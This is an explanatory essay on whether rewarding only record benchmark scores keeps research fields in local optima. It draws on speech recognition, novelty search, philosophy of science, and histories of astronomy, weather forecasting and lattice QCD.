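The front end of a typical speech recogniser turned sound into numbers, describing it in overlapping stretches of about 25 milliseconds that started 10 milliseconds apart. The back end, a hidden Markov model, calculated which words were most likely to have produced those numbers. Morgan and colleagues wanted a front end that described 500 milliseconds or more at once, partly because people are poor at identifying speech sounds from clips shorter than about 100 milliseconds.

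The standard back end handles such long descriptions badly because it treats each one as fresh evidence. Neighbouring 25-millisecond windows share 60 per cent of their sound, but neighbouring 500-millisecond windows share 98 per cent, so the back end counts nearly the same evidence again and again. Morgan and colleagues point out that the usual front and back ends evolved together, which puts a new front end at a disadvantage when people test it with the old back end.

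The error rates below are invented, but they show how this produces a local optimum.

| | Old back end | New back end |
|---|---|---|
| **Old front end** | 10% | 14% |
| **New front end** | 14% | 7% |

Either change alone raises the error rate by four points, but making both lowers it by three. Researchers who test one change at a time, which is normally good practice, would reject both.

Hermansky (1998) described the same difficulty from experience in *Should recognizers have ears?*. Many things can go wrong in a complicated speech recogniser, and he found that at least one usually does when somebody replaces an old technique with a new one. He was trying to build in knowledge of human hearing, and he suspected that people were also testing such methods on the wrong recordings. The conventional front end already worked well on clean laboratory speech, so tests on that speech would not reveal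 a new method's advantage in noisy rooms.

Hermansky and Morgan recall a 2003 workshop at which Jordan Cohen asked where the beauty was in their field, speech recognition. They took him to mean that recognisers had become collections of modules, each of which had lowered the error rate when it was added, but many of which now interfered with one another. This reminded them of an earlier remark that the field seemed to be "attempting to do long division using Roman numerals". A clerk who had used Roman numerals for twenty years would probably have been slower at first with Arabic ones, so in an early test Roman numerals would probably have scored better, even though they are the worse method for division.

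### Was there a deeper valley to find?

dblp's *Speech Communication, Volume 18* lists ten replies published with the 1996 paper, most of them only a page or two long. The longest was by Frederick Jelinek, whose group at IBM had done much to establish statistical speech recognition. People associated Jelinek with the saying that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that a machine need not imitate nature to do the same job. In his reply he wrote that "airplanes do not flap wings but have wings nevertheless", and accepted that researchers should try to use what they know about hearing and speech production. So the leading advocate of the established method agreed with its critics about where to look for improvements, though that doesn't settle whether anyone should publish the attempts that do worse.

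Another reply came from Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who also compared recognisers with people. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reviewed tests on six collections of speech, with vocabularies from ten words to more than 65,000. Even on clear recordings of people reading aloud, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners.

Human performance is good evidence that much lower error rates were possible, but weaker evidence that researchers were stuck in a local optimum. They might have matched it by steadily improving their existing methods with more data and faster computers. The comparison with people does not show that continued tuning would have failed.

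### Accepting worse results on purpose

Computer scientists had already met this problem in programs that search for good designs. One remedy, *simulated annealing*, dates from 1983 and takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. The program makes a random change to its current design and always keeps an improvement. If the change makes the error worse by an amount Δ, the program still keeps it with probability

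exp(−Δ/T)

The number T, known as the temperature, starts high and gradually falls.

In the invented table above, replacing only the front end raises the error by 4 points. The program would accept that change 37 per cent of the time at a temperature of 4, 14 per cent of the time at 2, and about once in 3,000 attempts at 0.5. Once it has accepted the change, it can replace the back end too and reach an error of 7 per cent. Going back would require a rise of 7 points, which the program would accept only 3 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. The program therefore leaves the worse pair more easily than the better one, and will probably have the better pair when the temperature gets too low for it to switch.

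If the temperature were near zero from the start, the program would keep the old pair indefinitely. A field that published only record scores would search the same way. But even simulated annealing rejects most changes that make the result much worse, so it doesn't support publishing every method that loses.

Unlike the program, which gives up its better design when it accepts a worse one, a research field can keep both. People can go on using a recogniser with 10 per cent errors after a journal prints a paper about one with 14 per cent. A field can therefore be more tolerant of worse results than the formula suggests. But the thousands of people who work in a field don't all start from the same place, so one group's local optimum traps the whole field only if everybody else is in the same valley or can't sustain work outside it.

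### Five years without a paper

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the established method gets 10 per cent of words wrong and improves by 0.2 percentage points a year. A new method starts at 14 per cent and improves by 1 point a year.

| Year | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 10.0% |
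| 5 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 8.0% |

The new method draws level after

(14 − 10) / (1 − 0.2) = 5 years

and is ahead from then on. Five years is about the length of a doctorate. A student who began work on the new method in year 0 would have nothing that beats the established one until it was time to look for a job. A fellow student who tuned the established method could report a record every year, even though a gain of 0.2 points on 10,000 test items is smaller than the standard error of a single score.

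The waiting time depends heavily on where the new method starts and how fast it improves. If it started at 12 per cent, it would draw level in two and a half years, and a patient supervisor might let the student continue. If it started at 14 per cent but improved by only half a point a year, it would need more than thirteen years, longer than most people could wait under any publishing system.

The example also assumes that the student can't publish anything along the way, which is true only if the new method is worse on every task and by every measure that reviewers care about. A method that makes more errors overall might still run faster, need less data or work better in noise, and the student could write a paper about that. Hermansky recommended looking for improvements in real environments where conventional techniques failed.

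Work that takes several years to succeed can get funding, though the argument also assumes it cannot. From 2002 DARPA, whose tests had brought the standard into speech research, paid for a project called "Novel Approaches" to end recognisers' dependence on short stretches of sound. Morgan and colleagues, who worked on it at five sites, wrote in 2005 that gains first seen on small tasks were now appearing on large ones, eight years after the call for higher error rates. The project's models for handling longer stretches of sound were still at an early stage.

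Finally, the example assumes that no venue accepts partial results. At least one did, since Bourlard told a major conference about several methods that were still making recognition worse. But he was already well known, and he presented them as part of a general argument about the field. A student with a single such method would have had a harder time. Hermansky and Morgan evidently thought outlets were still scarce in 2003, since they wrote for a new journal that they hoped would publish well-designed experiments with unexpected results.

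### Ways round the hill

Speech researchers could sometimes use the new method without replacing the old one. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* (Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, 1999) combined an unconventional front end with conventional models in a system for transcribing broadcast news. Each model estimated how likely each speech sound was, and the system merged the estimates.

A weaker model can help a stronger one in this way if it makes different mistakes. Suppose somebody says "b". The conventional model, which is usually better, gives "p" a probability of 55 per cent and "b" 45 per cent, so alone it gets this sound wrong. The new model gives "p" 20 per cent and "b" 80 per cent. The average is 37.5 per cent for "p" and 62.5 per cent for "b", so the combined model correctly chooses "b". The new model might do worse than the conventional one on most recordings and still lower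 the combined error rate.

Morgan and colleagues got their later gains in a similar way. They added the numbers from their long windows to the usual ones and passed both to an ordinary hidden Markov model. On conversations recorded for a government evaluation in 2004, the word error rate fell from 20.3 to 18.3 per cent. In four experiments, with 23 to 2,000 hours of training data, they cut errors by between 7 and 10.5 per cent, so the result was unlikely to be a fluke of one test. Three of the fifteen people who reported these reductions had earlier called for higher error rates.

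The same researchers also presented a method as an improvement although it did worse than the conventional system. Their new front end, which fitted smooth curves to the changing loudness of speech, had an error rate of 5.3 per cent on a small task of recognising numbers. They used as their baseline a closely related experimental front end, which had an error rate of 5.9 per cent, and suggested that the new one might be useful inside a larger system. This choice of baseline was reasonable, because the two experimental front ends differed in the one feature they wanted to study, and they said openly that both were worse than the conventional system.

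Researchers have other ways to reach a better method when they can change more than the algorithm. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, describes applied machine learning as a search among combinations of a target, a dataset and an algorithm. The target includes what the system should predict, for which people, and what counts as success. Competitors on a benchmark can change only the algorithm, but people in industry can often collect different data or change what a product tries to predict. If no small change to an algorithm improves its results on a fixed dataset, better examples might still improve them quickly.

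In general, researchers are less likely to get stuck when they can make more kinds of change. If each kind had an even chance of making matters worse, independently of the others, a system with two possible changes would be at a local optimum one time in four, and a system with twenty about one time in a million. Real machine learning systems have far more than twenty. But this calculation fits a new system much better than one tuned for years, because researchers have already made most of the changes that help the older system. The changes that remain mostly hurt, as Bourlard said.

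Nor does a way round necessarily lead all the way to the better design. Morgan and colleagues kept the old back end, and they suspected that it was hiding some of the benefit of the new front end. Combining methods also makes a system larger and harder to alter, which may deepen the valley for the next person with a new idea. (Neural networks did eventually replace most of the old recogniser.)

### A robot in a maze

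The best-known experiments on this problem come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and selects among them over many generations. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem *deceptive* if rewarding progress towards the goal leads the search away from the steps needed to reach it. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer has to push both fingers further in to get them out.

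One experiment tested this with simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The ordinary version of the search favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

In the other version, *novelty search*, the program ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere unusual. It scored each robot by its average distance from the k nearest finishing points of other robots, past and present:

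novelty(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, x₁) + … + dist(x, x_k)]

A robot scored low if it stopped in a dead end where many others had stopped, and high if it reached an unexplored corridor, even one that led away from the goal.

| Search method | Attempts that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing near the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 4 of 40 |
| Reward for novelty | 39 of 40 |

In the harder maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing at random. In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, while the search that rewarded progress needed about 56,000. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged walker, and those from novelty search walked significantly further.

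Stanley argued in slides for a workshop on innovation that the implications extend well beyond computer science. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress towards it helps in choosing the next step. The same reasoning might apply to research. Someone trying to improve a recogniser by a tenth of a point can trust the error rate as a guide, but someone who wants a machine that understands conversation has less reason to think that a system with slightly fewer errors is closer to that goal.

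But Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result shows what happens in a deceptive problem, not how common such problems are. The maze was also small and enclosed. When they opened the outer wall, so that robots could keep finding new places outside, novelty search succeeded only about one time in twenty. Research is similarly open-ended, since there are endless ways to build a new kind of recogniser and most of them don't work.

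It is also easier to simulate 18,000 robots on a computer than to try many new recognisers, since each attempt may take a research group a year. Novelty search still needs a test to detect when a robot has reached the goal. Similarly, a field could keep its benchmarks for checking whether a method has succeeded, without using them to decide which unfinished methods deserve more work.

### Dividing the work

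Even if most researchers should improve the best method, not all of them necessarily should. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community may do best if some people work on the less promising approach. He also argued that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among the approaches better than scientists who care only about the truth.

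An invented example shows how this works. Ten researchers can choose between an old and a new approach, and with n people working on each, the chances of success are

old: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)  new: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

If all ten choose the old approach, the chance that somebody solves the problem is about 60 per cent. If seven choose the old approach and three the new one, and the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance is about 70 per cent.

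Now suppose each successful approach earns a prize, which the people who worked on it share equally. When all ten are on the old approach, each can expect 6 per cent of a prize, and the first to switch to the new one can expect 15 per cent. Ambition therefore leads them to a sensible division of labour, with seven on the old approach and three on the new, because everyone then expects between 8 and 9 per cent and nobody would gain by switching.

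The effect Kitcher described depends on nobody being rewarded before an approach succeeds. When a field rewards each small improvement, people working on the old approach also publish papers every year, while those working on the new one publish none. If those papers are worth more than about 9 per cent of a prize to each person, even someone working alone on the new approach would do better to leave it. Rewarding every improvement can therefore undo the effect, even if nobody intends to discourage the new approach.

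Kitcher's model assumes that scientists know the chances of success in advance, which real scientists don't. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) dropped that assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. They simulated scientists exploring an unknown landscape in which height represented the importance of what a research approach could reveal. Loners ignored everyone else, followers preferred approaches near those already tried, and mavericks avoided approaches already tried. Communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and mavericks did far better than both. In mixed communities, mavericks also made followers more productive.

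Other philosophers disputed this. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions to errors and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Their more general model also gave reason to doubt that scientists gain much by learning from one another when the landscape is complicated. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, found it suspicious that the original model made it best for everybody to be a maverick, and blamed implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's model, a community benefits from having both explorers and followers under some conditions.

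From 2007 onwards, Kevin Zollman used simulations to study how much scientists should tell each other. The simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, one of which is slightly better, and share their results. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can persuade the whole community to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer but settle on the better treatment more often. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this advantage appears only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the difference between the treatments is hard to detect.

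A public leaderboard resembles Zollman's fully connected community, because everyone sees every score immediately. However, his better treatment is better from the start and only looks worse by chance, so testing more patients would show that it is better. More test data would only confirm that a recogniser with 14 per cent errors is worse than one with 10. None of these simulations can determine what share of a conference's papers should be about unpopular methods, because the answer depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for real research.

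### Most worse methods stay worse

A method that scores below the current best is usually a worse method. Hermansky and Morgan themselves thought it unlikely that any particular experiment would reveal the best possible recogniser. They wanted researchers to publish failures partly because failures show where a technique stops working, which is useful even if no better technique follows.

Suppose 1,000 methods start out scoring worse than the best one, but ten of them would eventually overtake it. If expert reviewers recognised eight of those ten and mistakenly accepted one in ten of the other 990, they would publish 107 methods, 99 of which would never overtake the best. Real reviewers are probably less accurate, given how often two committees at the same conference disagree. If reviewers instead accepted only methods that already beat the best score, they would reject all 1,000, including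 the ten that would eventually overtake it.

Whether eight better methods justify 99 dead ends depends on what happens after publication. Publishing a paper about a dead end costs little and may save someone else from trying the same thing. But funding all 107 groups for five more years would be expensive, so a funder would need a much better way to choose among them.

Early progress may not help reviewers much in identifying the better method either. The new method in the earlier example starts at 14 per cent errors and improves by 1 point a year. Another method might also start at 14 and gain 1 point in the first year, but then gain a fifth less each year than the year before. It would never get below 9 per cent or catch the established method. After one year, both new methods are at 13 per cent. After two, they are at 12.0 and 12.2, a difference that chance could easily produce on 10,000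 test items. A reviewer who sees only those scores can't tell which method will overtake the established one in three years' time, and would have to ask why each is improving.

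## Have the physical sciences kept working on methods that predicted worse?

Physical scientists have sometimes spent decades on methods that predicted no better than existing ones, or worse, but less steadily than popular histories suggest. Copernicus's astronomy was roughly as accurate as Ptolemy's from the start. Meteorologists mostly ignored calculated forecasts for more than twenty years after the first one failed. Particle physicists are the best example, because they kept improving an inaccurate calculation for almost thirty years. In the two modern cases, funders willing to pay for computers seem to have mattered more than journals willing to publish poor predictions.

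### Copernicus against Ptolemy

In the second century Ptolemy put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. He described each planet as moving round a small circle, an *epicycle*, whose centre moved round a larger one. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system with the Sun at the centre, though still built from circles. Most astronomers calculated positions from ready-made tables. The Alfonsine Tables from thirteenth-century Spain followed Ptolemy, and Erasmus Reinhold's Prutenic Tables of 1551 followed Copernicus.

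Astronomers around 1500 were still using Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet, although the popular story says they had added dozens that Copernicus then removed. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, used the Alfonsine Tables, which are based on Ptolemy's scheme, to compute three centuries of daily positions, and these matched the predictions astronomers had published around 1500. To follow the Sun, Moon and planets along the zodiac, Ptolemy needed 15 circles and Copernicus needed 18.

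Gingerich found no great gain in accuracy either. Both systems sometimes misplaced Mars by about 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Errors that large lasted only a few weeks every 32 years, and Gingerich thinks nobody had noticed them for centuries. He concludes that Copernicus wanted a better design. Astronomers using Ptolemy's system could make each planet's circles any size, but putting the Sun at the centre fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits.

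*Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, an essay in the online review Inference, disputes the view that the two systems were equally accurate. It uses the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who compared his observations with both systems' predictions between 1564 and 1601. The table shows how often each system's prediction was closer to the observed position along the zodiac.

| | Comparisons | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy closer |
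|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 51 | 7 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 35 | 7 |
| Saturn | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| Mercury | 32 | 20 | 11 |
| Venus | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Moon | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Sun | 73 | 15 | 54 |

Copernicus's predictions were closer than Ptolemy's in 172 of the 301 comparisons. For Saturn, Copernicus was typically ahead by two degrees when he was closer, while Ptolemy was typically ahead by a twentieth of a degree when he was. But Ptolemy did better on the Sun and on how far north or south the outer planets appeared, where he was closer in 84 of 132 comparisons. The totals overstate the evidence, because many observations came from successive nights and so are not independent. Thirteen of the Mars comparisons date from six weeks in the summer of 1593, when both systems were wrong by several degrees.

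Tycho's comparison tested the numbers in the tables as well as the theories behind them. Gingerich found that the Alfonsine Tables used almost exactly Ptolemy's numbers, which were about fourteen centuries old by Tycho's time. Copernicus had adjusted his to newer observations. Some of Copernicus's lead may therefore have come from this adjustment, as when a machine learning team compares a freshly tuned method with an old baseline.

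Copernicus's system predicted better than the older one for some purposes and worse for others, and large errors remained for more than eighty years. Johannes Kepler's Rudolphine Tables of 1627 then cut the errors for Mars from degrees to minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, had each planet speed up as it neared the Sun, and made the Earth's motion vary in the same way as the other planets'. Historians disagree about how much each change contributed. Much of the worst error may have come from an outdated value for the direction in which Mars's orbit is longest, and Tycho Brahe's group had probably corrected that value before Kepler joined it.

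The first scientific journals date from the 1660s, so no journal editor had any part in this. Copernicus lived on his income as a cathedral canon. The king of Denmark paid for Tycho's observatory, and Emperor Rudolf II later employed both Tycho and Kepler. Even so, Copernicus's printer thought buyers wanted predictions. According to the University of Cambridge's *Copernicus and Astronomical Tables*, the printer used the title page to advertise how easily readers could calculate with the book's tables, though they were incomplete and not very useful.

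### Calculating the weather

A century ago, forecasters looked for an old weather map that resembled the current one and expected the weather to develop as it had then. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wanted to calculate the weather from the laws of physics instead. His method divided the atmosphere into a grid, used the measured winds and pressures to work out how fast each quantity was changing, calculated the values a few hours later, and repeated the process.

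Lynch's *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* describes the one forecast that Richardson worked out, which he published in 1922. He calculated that the air pressure at a place in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the usual difference between a violent storm and a fine day. The pressure there had hardly changed, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate.

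The fault was mostly in the starting data. Richardson's figures for wind and pressure were slightly out of balance, which set off huge, fast waves in the calculation that the real atmosphere did not contain. Lynch repeated the forecast on a computer and got the same 145. When he filtered out the imbalance before running it, the predicted change fell below 1. Richardson's method needed only one more step to give a sensible answer, but in 1922 nobody could have known that. Max Margules had already shown in 1904 that one obvious way of calculating pressure changes was bound to fail (Lynch 2004, *Richardson's Forecast*). Richardson also estimated that calculating the weather as fast as it happened would take 64,000 people, and few scientists followed him.

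But Richardson had printed the failed calculation in full, on 23 forms that anyone could check. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was building a computer at Princeton, gathered leading meteorologists there, and they discussed Richardson's forecast at length. By then weather balloons were radioing measurements from high in the atmosphere, and mathematicians knew how short the time steps had to be. One of the meteorologists, Jule Charney, later simplified the equations so that the troublesome waves could not arise. In 1950 his group made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to run, and the results looked reasonably like the real weather. The group published the forecasts that year in the journal *Tellus*, although they were no use to a working forecaster.

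The US Navy backed the project from 1946, and the Weather Bureau and the Air Force also gave grants. Some of the hopes behind it were military. History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer* mentions the idea of ruining Soviet harvests with an artificial drought.

Charney's first model treated the atmosphere as a single layer. His group then built models with two and three layers, which could in principle show how storms form. After some tuning, these models reproduced a severe storm of November 1950 fairly well, and the problem seemed to be solved.

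In 1955 a joint forecasting unit of the three American weather services began issuing forecasts twice a day (Shuman 1979, *Weather Prediction*). Frederick Shuman, its first employee, later admitted that the models it started with soon turned out to have "very serious defects" (quoted in *The decade the forecast got good*, 2026). The models with several layers were consistently worse than the single-layer one, so the Princeton group's success with the 1950 storm had been something of a fluke. Machine learning researchers would recognise the problem of a model tuned on one example and not yet tested on others. The unit did not have a useful model until 1958, and that model had a single layer.

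Shuman gives a formula for the skill of a forecast:

skill = 2 × (70 − S₁)

S₁ measures the error in the predicted pattern of pressure. A chart that scores 70 is worthless and has a skill of 0, while one that scores 20 is almost perfect and has a skill of 100. According to *Numerical Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1977), the skill of 36-hour forecasts for the air about five and a half kilometres up rose from about 30 to about 60 in the twenty years after computers arrived. Calculated forecasts for that height became more accurate than human ones between about 1958 and 1960. They took longer to do so for weather at the ground, which the early models were too simple to predict well. Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply around 1960 and then hardly at all for fifteen years.

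The layered models eventually predicted better. In 1966 the American service introduced one with six layers and equations closer to Richardson's, and S₁ for one-day forecasts immediately fell by about five points, equivalent to a gain of ten points of skill. The Americans had relied on a simple model while they developed the complicated ones, which didn't work yet. The British Meteorological Office considered single-layer models inadequate and never used them, which is partly why it had no working computer forecast until the end of 1965.

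Calculated forecasts therefore took 36 years to become useful, but meteorologists largely left the method alone until they had a computer and funding. They then spent about twelve years making it work.

### Quarks on a grid

Protons and neutrons are *hadrons*, particles made of smaller particles called quarks. By the mid-1970s physicists had a promising theory of the force between quarks, quantum chromodynamics (QCD). It worked well for high-energy collisions, where the force is weak. At ordinary energies the force is strong and nobody could solve the equations, so physicists could not derive the mass of a proton from the theory or explain why no experiment had found a quark on its own.

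Ukawa (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD*, describes how Kenneth Wilson approached this in 1974. Wilson replaced continuous space and time with a grid of separate points, a *lattice*. He then showed that if the force is strong enough, the energy needed to hold a quark and an antiquark a long distance R apart is

E(R) ≈ σR

where σ is a constant. The energy keeps growing with distance, so separating them completely would take an infinite amount. This offered an explanation of why quarks never appear alone, but it gave no accurate numbers. The result held for points about half a femtometre apart, more than half the radius of a proton, and on a grid that coarse a proton is little more than a dot.

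Physicists were slow to adopt Wilson's idea because few of them could use it to calculate physical quantities. Starting in 1979, they used computers to sample possible arrangements of the fields at random and average the results. They could then calculate the masses of hadrons and compare them with experiment.

| Year | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | First hadron masses, one on a lattice of 6 × 6 × 6 × 12 points | Showed that the approach could work |
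| 1993 | One year on a purpose-built computer | Agreed with experiment, but with errors of about 10% for relatives of the proton |
| 2000 | Half a year on a computer 55 times faster | Precise enough to show that some masses were 5 to 10% wrong |
| 2008 | Better algorithms and more realistic quarks | Agreed with experiment, with errors of 2 to 5% for all but one particle (13%) |

Until the late 1990s most physicists left out the pairs of quarks and antiquarks that constantly appear and vanish inside a hadron, because including them took too much computing. They knew this was wrong, but in 1993 the other errors were large enough to hide the resulting error. The much more precise calculation in 2000 clearly disagreed with experiment, which made the method look worse and confirmed that physicists had to include the pairs. In the mid-2000s they found ways to speed up the slowest part of the calculation,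 which helped them include the pairs with quark masses close to the real values.

Physicists already had much simpler ways of predicting some of these masses. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann noticed a regular spacing in the masses of related particles and used it to predict the mass of an undiscovered one, the omega-minus, to within about 1 per cent. Rules like this would probably have beaten lattice calculations on a leaderboard for hadron masses for all 34 years, and perhaps afterwards. But they only relate a particle's mass to the measured masses of others in its family. The 2008 calculation started from three measured masses and derived the others from QCD.

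Lattice calculations also answered questions that the simple rules could not, such as how heavy the strange quark is. Nobody can isolate a quark and weigh it, and in 1998 the standard reference work gave the strange quark's mass as between 60 and 170 million electronvolts. By 2012, largely because of lattice results, it gave 95 million, plus or minus 5 million.

Physicists could also see where most of their errors came from. They could reduce random error by taking more samples, and other errors by using a finer grid, a larger box or lighter quarks. All of these needed more computing, and computers were getting faster every year, so physicists had reason to expect improvement before they saw it. The university groups relied mainly on public research money, but companies helped too. Don Weingarten built the machine for the 1993 calculation at IBM, and a later lattice computer led to IBM's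 commercial Blue Gene.

### Did journals or money matter more?

Scientists published all of this work when it could not beat the alternatives. Richardson's forecast appeared in a book, Charney's in *Tellus* and Wilson's theory in *Physical Review D*. Physics journals could also accept such papers today, because their criteria reward new techniques and steps towards solving important problems.

But publication did not keep researchers working on calculated forecasts after 1922. Work resumed when the Navy paid for a research group, and it continued through the bad early years because the weather services wanted forecasts and were able to wait for better ones. Shuman thought the officials who made these decisions deserved more credit than they usually get. He worked for them, which may have biased him, but the dates support his view. Lattice physicists likewise needed years of computer time,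 which journals could not provide.

Publication still helped, since von Neumann's meteorologists could study Richardson's mistake only because he had published it. We know much less about methods whose inventors could not publish, so these histories can't show that journals never hindered such work.

### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

Tycho preferred Copernicus's arrangement of the planets but never believed that the Earth moves. In his own compromise, the other planets circle the Sun, and the Sun circles the Earth. To describe attitudes like this, philosophers distinguish *acceptance*, treating a theory as established, from *pursuit*, thinking it worth working on.

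Larry Laudan developed the distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if it is still behind. By that rule, engineers should keep using a speech recogniser with a 10 per cent error rate, while researchers may reasonably work on one with a 14 per cent error rate that is improving faster. Researchers who follow the rule may end up pursuing a method whose early progress does not last.

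Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a whole *research programme*, a series of theories that share core assumptions, rather than a single theory. He called a programme progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if its supporters only explained away failures. He wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which might need decades before their predictions succeeded. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit this standard rules nothing out, because supporters can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos never set a deadline, but he thought journal editors should refuse papers from people who stayed with a degenerating programme, and foundations should refuse them money.

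More recent philosophers treat pursuit as a matter of costs and benefits. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, build on a model by Rune Nyrup in which scientists who pursue an idea may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has a value v and a probability p:

worth of pursuit = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ − expected cost

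Suppose an idea has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 30 units to science. There is a 60 per cent chance that researchers will show it to be wrong, which is worth 3 units because others can then avoid it, and a 30 per cent chance that they will learn nothing. The expected value is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 units. If the work takes 4 units' worth of resources, it is worth doing, even though it will probably fail. But if nobody publishes refutations, the researchers get no credit for the most likely outcome. Their own expected value is then only 3 units, less than the 4 they would put in, so they will sensibly choose something else.

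The model helps explain why scientists returned to Richardson's method. It had produced no better forecast by 1946, but scientists expected an electronic computer to make it far less work to use. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also note that scientists can reasonably pursue an idea they know to be false if they can use it to improve their techniques. Lattice physicists did this when they left out the short-lived quarks. Nyrup adds that a theory that would explain more if it were true is, other things being equal, more worth pursuing, which fits both Copernicus and Wilson. However, nobody knows the values and probabilities in advance, and an enthusiast can easily choose numbers that favour a pet idea.

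### The programmes that failed

Copernicus, Richardson and Wilson are famous because their ideas led to something better. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often it helps to keep working on a method that predicts worse, because they will miss the ideas that failed.

In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are spinning rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists then believed filled all of space. The idea promised to explain a great deal. In a perfect fluid such rings would last for ever, as atoms seemed to, and rings with different knots in them could be different elements. Leading British physicists worked on it for about twenty years, and J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, won a Cambridge prize for an essay on it. None of them managed to derive the correct spectrum of any element. Kelvin could not prove that the rings were stable,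 and he gave the theory up around 1890. (Mathematicians did get the first tables of knots out of it.)

The American government also spent two decades trying to weaken hurricanes. The Navy and the Weather Bureau, which both supported computer forecasting, started Project Stormfury in 1962, and it ran until 1983. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to freeze supercooled water, which is still liquid below its normal freezing point. Scientists hoped this would disturb the strongest winds. Crews treated four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent. Later observations showed that untreated hurricanes often weaken by as much, and that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for the method to work.

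These failures count against choosing which methods to support by how much they promise to explain, or by whether their patrons are rich and patient. Kelvin's theory promised to explain as much as Copernicus's did, and Stormfury had rich and patient patrons. Unlike Kelvin, lattice physicists had a list of known errors and a way to reduce each one. That may be a better sign of a method worth waiting for, but a handful of well-known cases can't establish it. To find out how often such patience leads to success, historians would have to start with a list drawn up before the results were known, such as all the grants one agency made in a single year.

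## Has the incentive delayed better methods in machine learning?

Conferences and journals published early versions of all five methods examined here, although most of the methods at first did worse than the established one on the tests that mattered. Neural networks took more than a decade to be accepted in speech recognition and computer vision, mainly because computers were too slow and, in vision, datasets were too small. Neural translation was accepted with almost no delay. The incentive to publish winning scores probably held back diffusion models the most, since few people worked on them for four years, but even there the evidence is indirect.

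### Speech recognition

The statistical recognisers that won DARPA's early tests came to describe each speech sound with a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell curves fitted to acoustic measurements. From the late 1980s a few groups replaced the mixture with a neural network, which estimated the probability of each speech sound from a short stretch of audio. A hidden Markov model then found the most likely words. Bourlard, one of the inventors of these *hybrid* systems, later argued that years of tuning can trap a field.

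By 1998 hybrids were well behind on difficult speech. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a hybrid that a European consortium entered in the 1998 DARPA test, with an error rate "some 30% higher" than the best systems'. The results listed in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) imply a wider gap. The hybrid got 21.7% and 20.0% of the words wrong on the two test sets, while IBM's conventional system got 14.5% and 12.4% wrong, so the hybrid made about 50 to 60% more errors. Robinson and colleagues blame much of the gap on their system's inability to adjust to each speaker's voice, which was partly a result of their choice to work on other things.

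Robinson and colleagues still published in a journal, and Morgan and colleagues presented a hybrid at DARPA's own workshop in 1999. A European Union research programme funded the consortium. Researchers also used neural networks to supply extra measurements to conventional recognisers, so the networks stayed in use inside the systems that were outperforming them.

The networks outperformed conventional systems about a decade later. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, pooled results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. On a standard test of telephone conversations, a network with seven hidden layers cut the word error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. That matched the result of a combination of conventional systems trained on nearly seven times as much speech.

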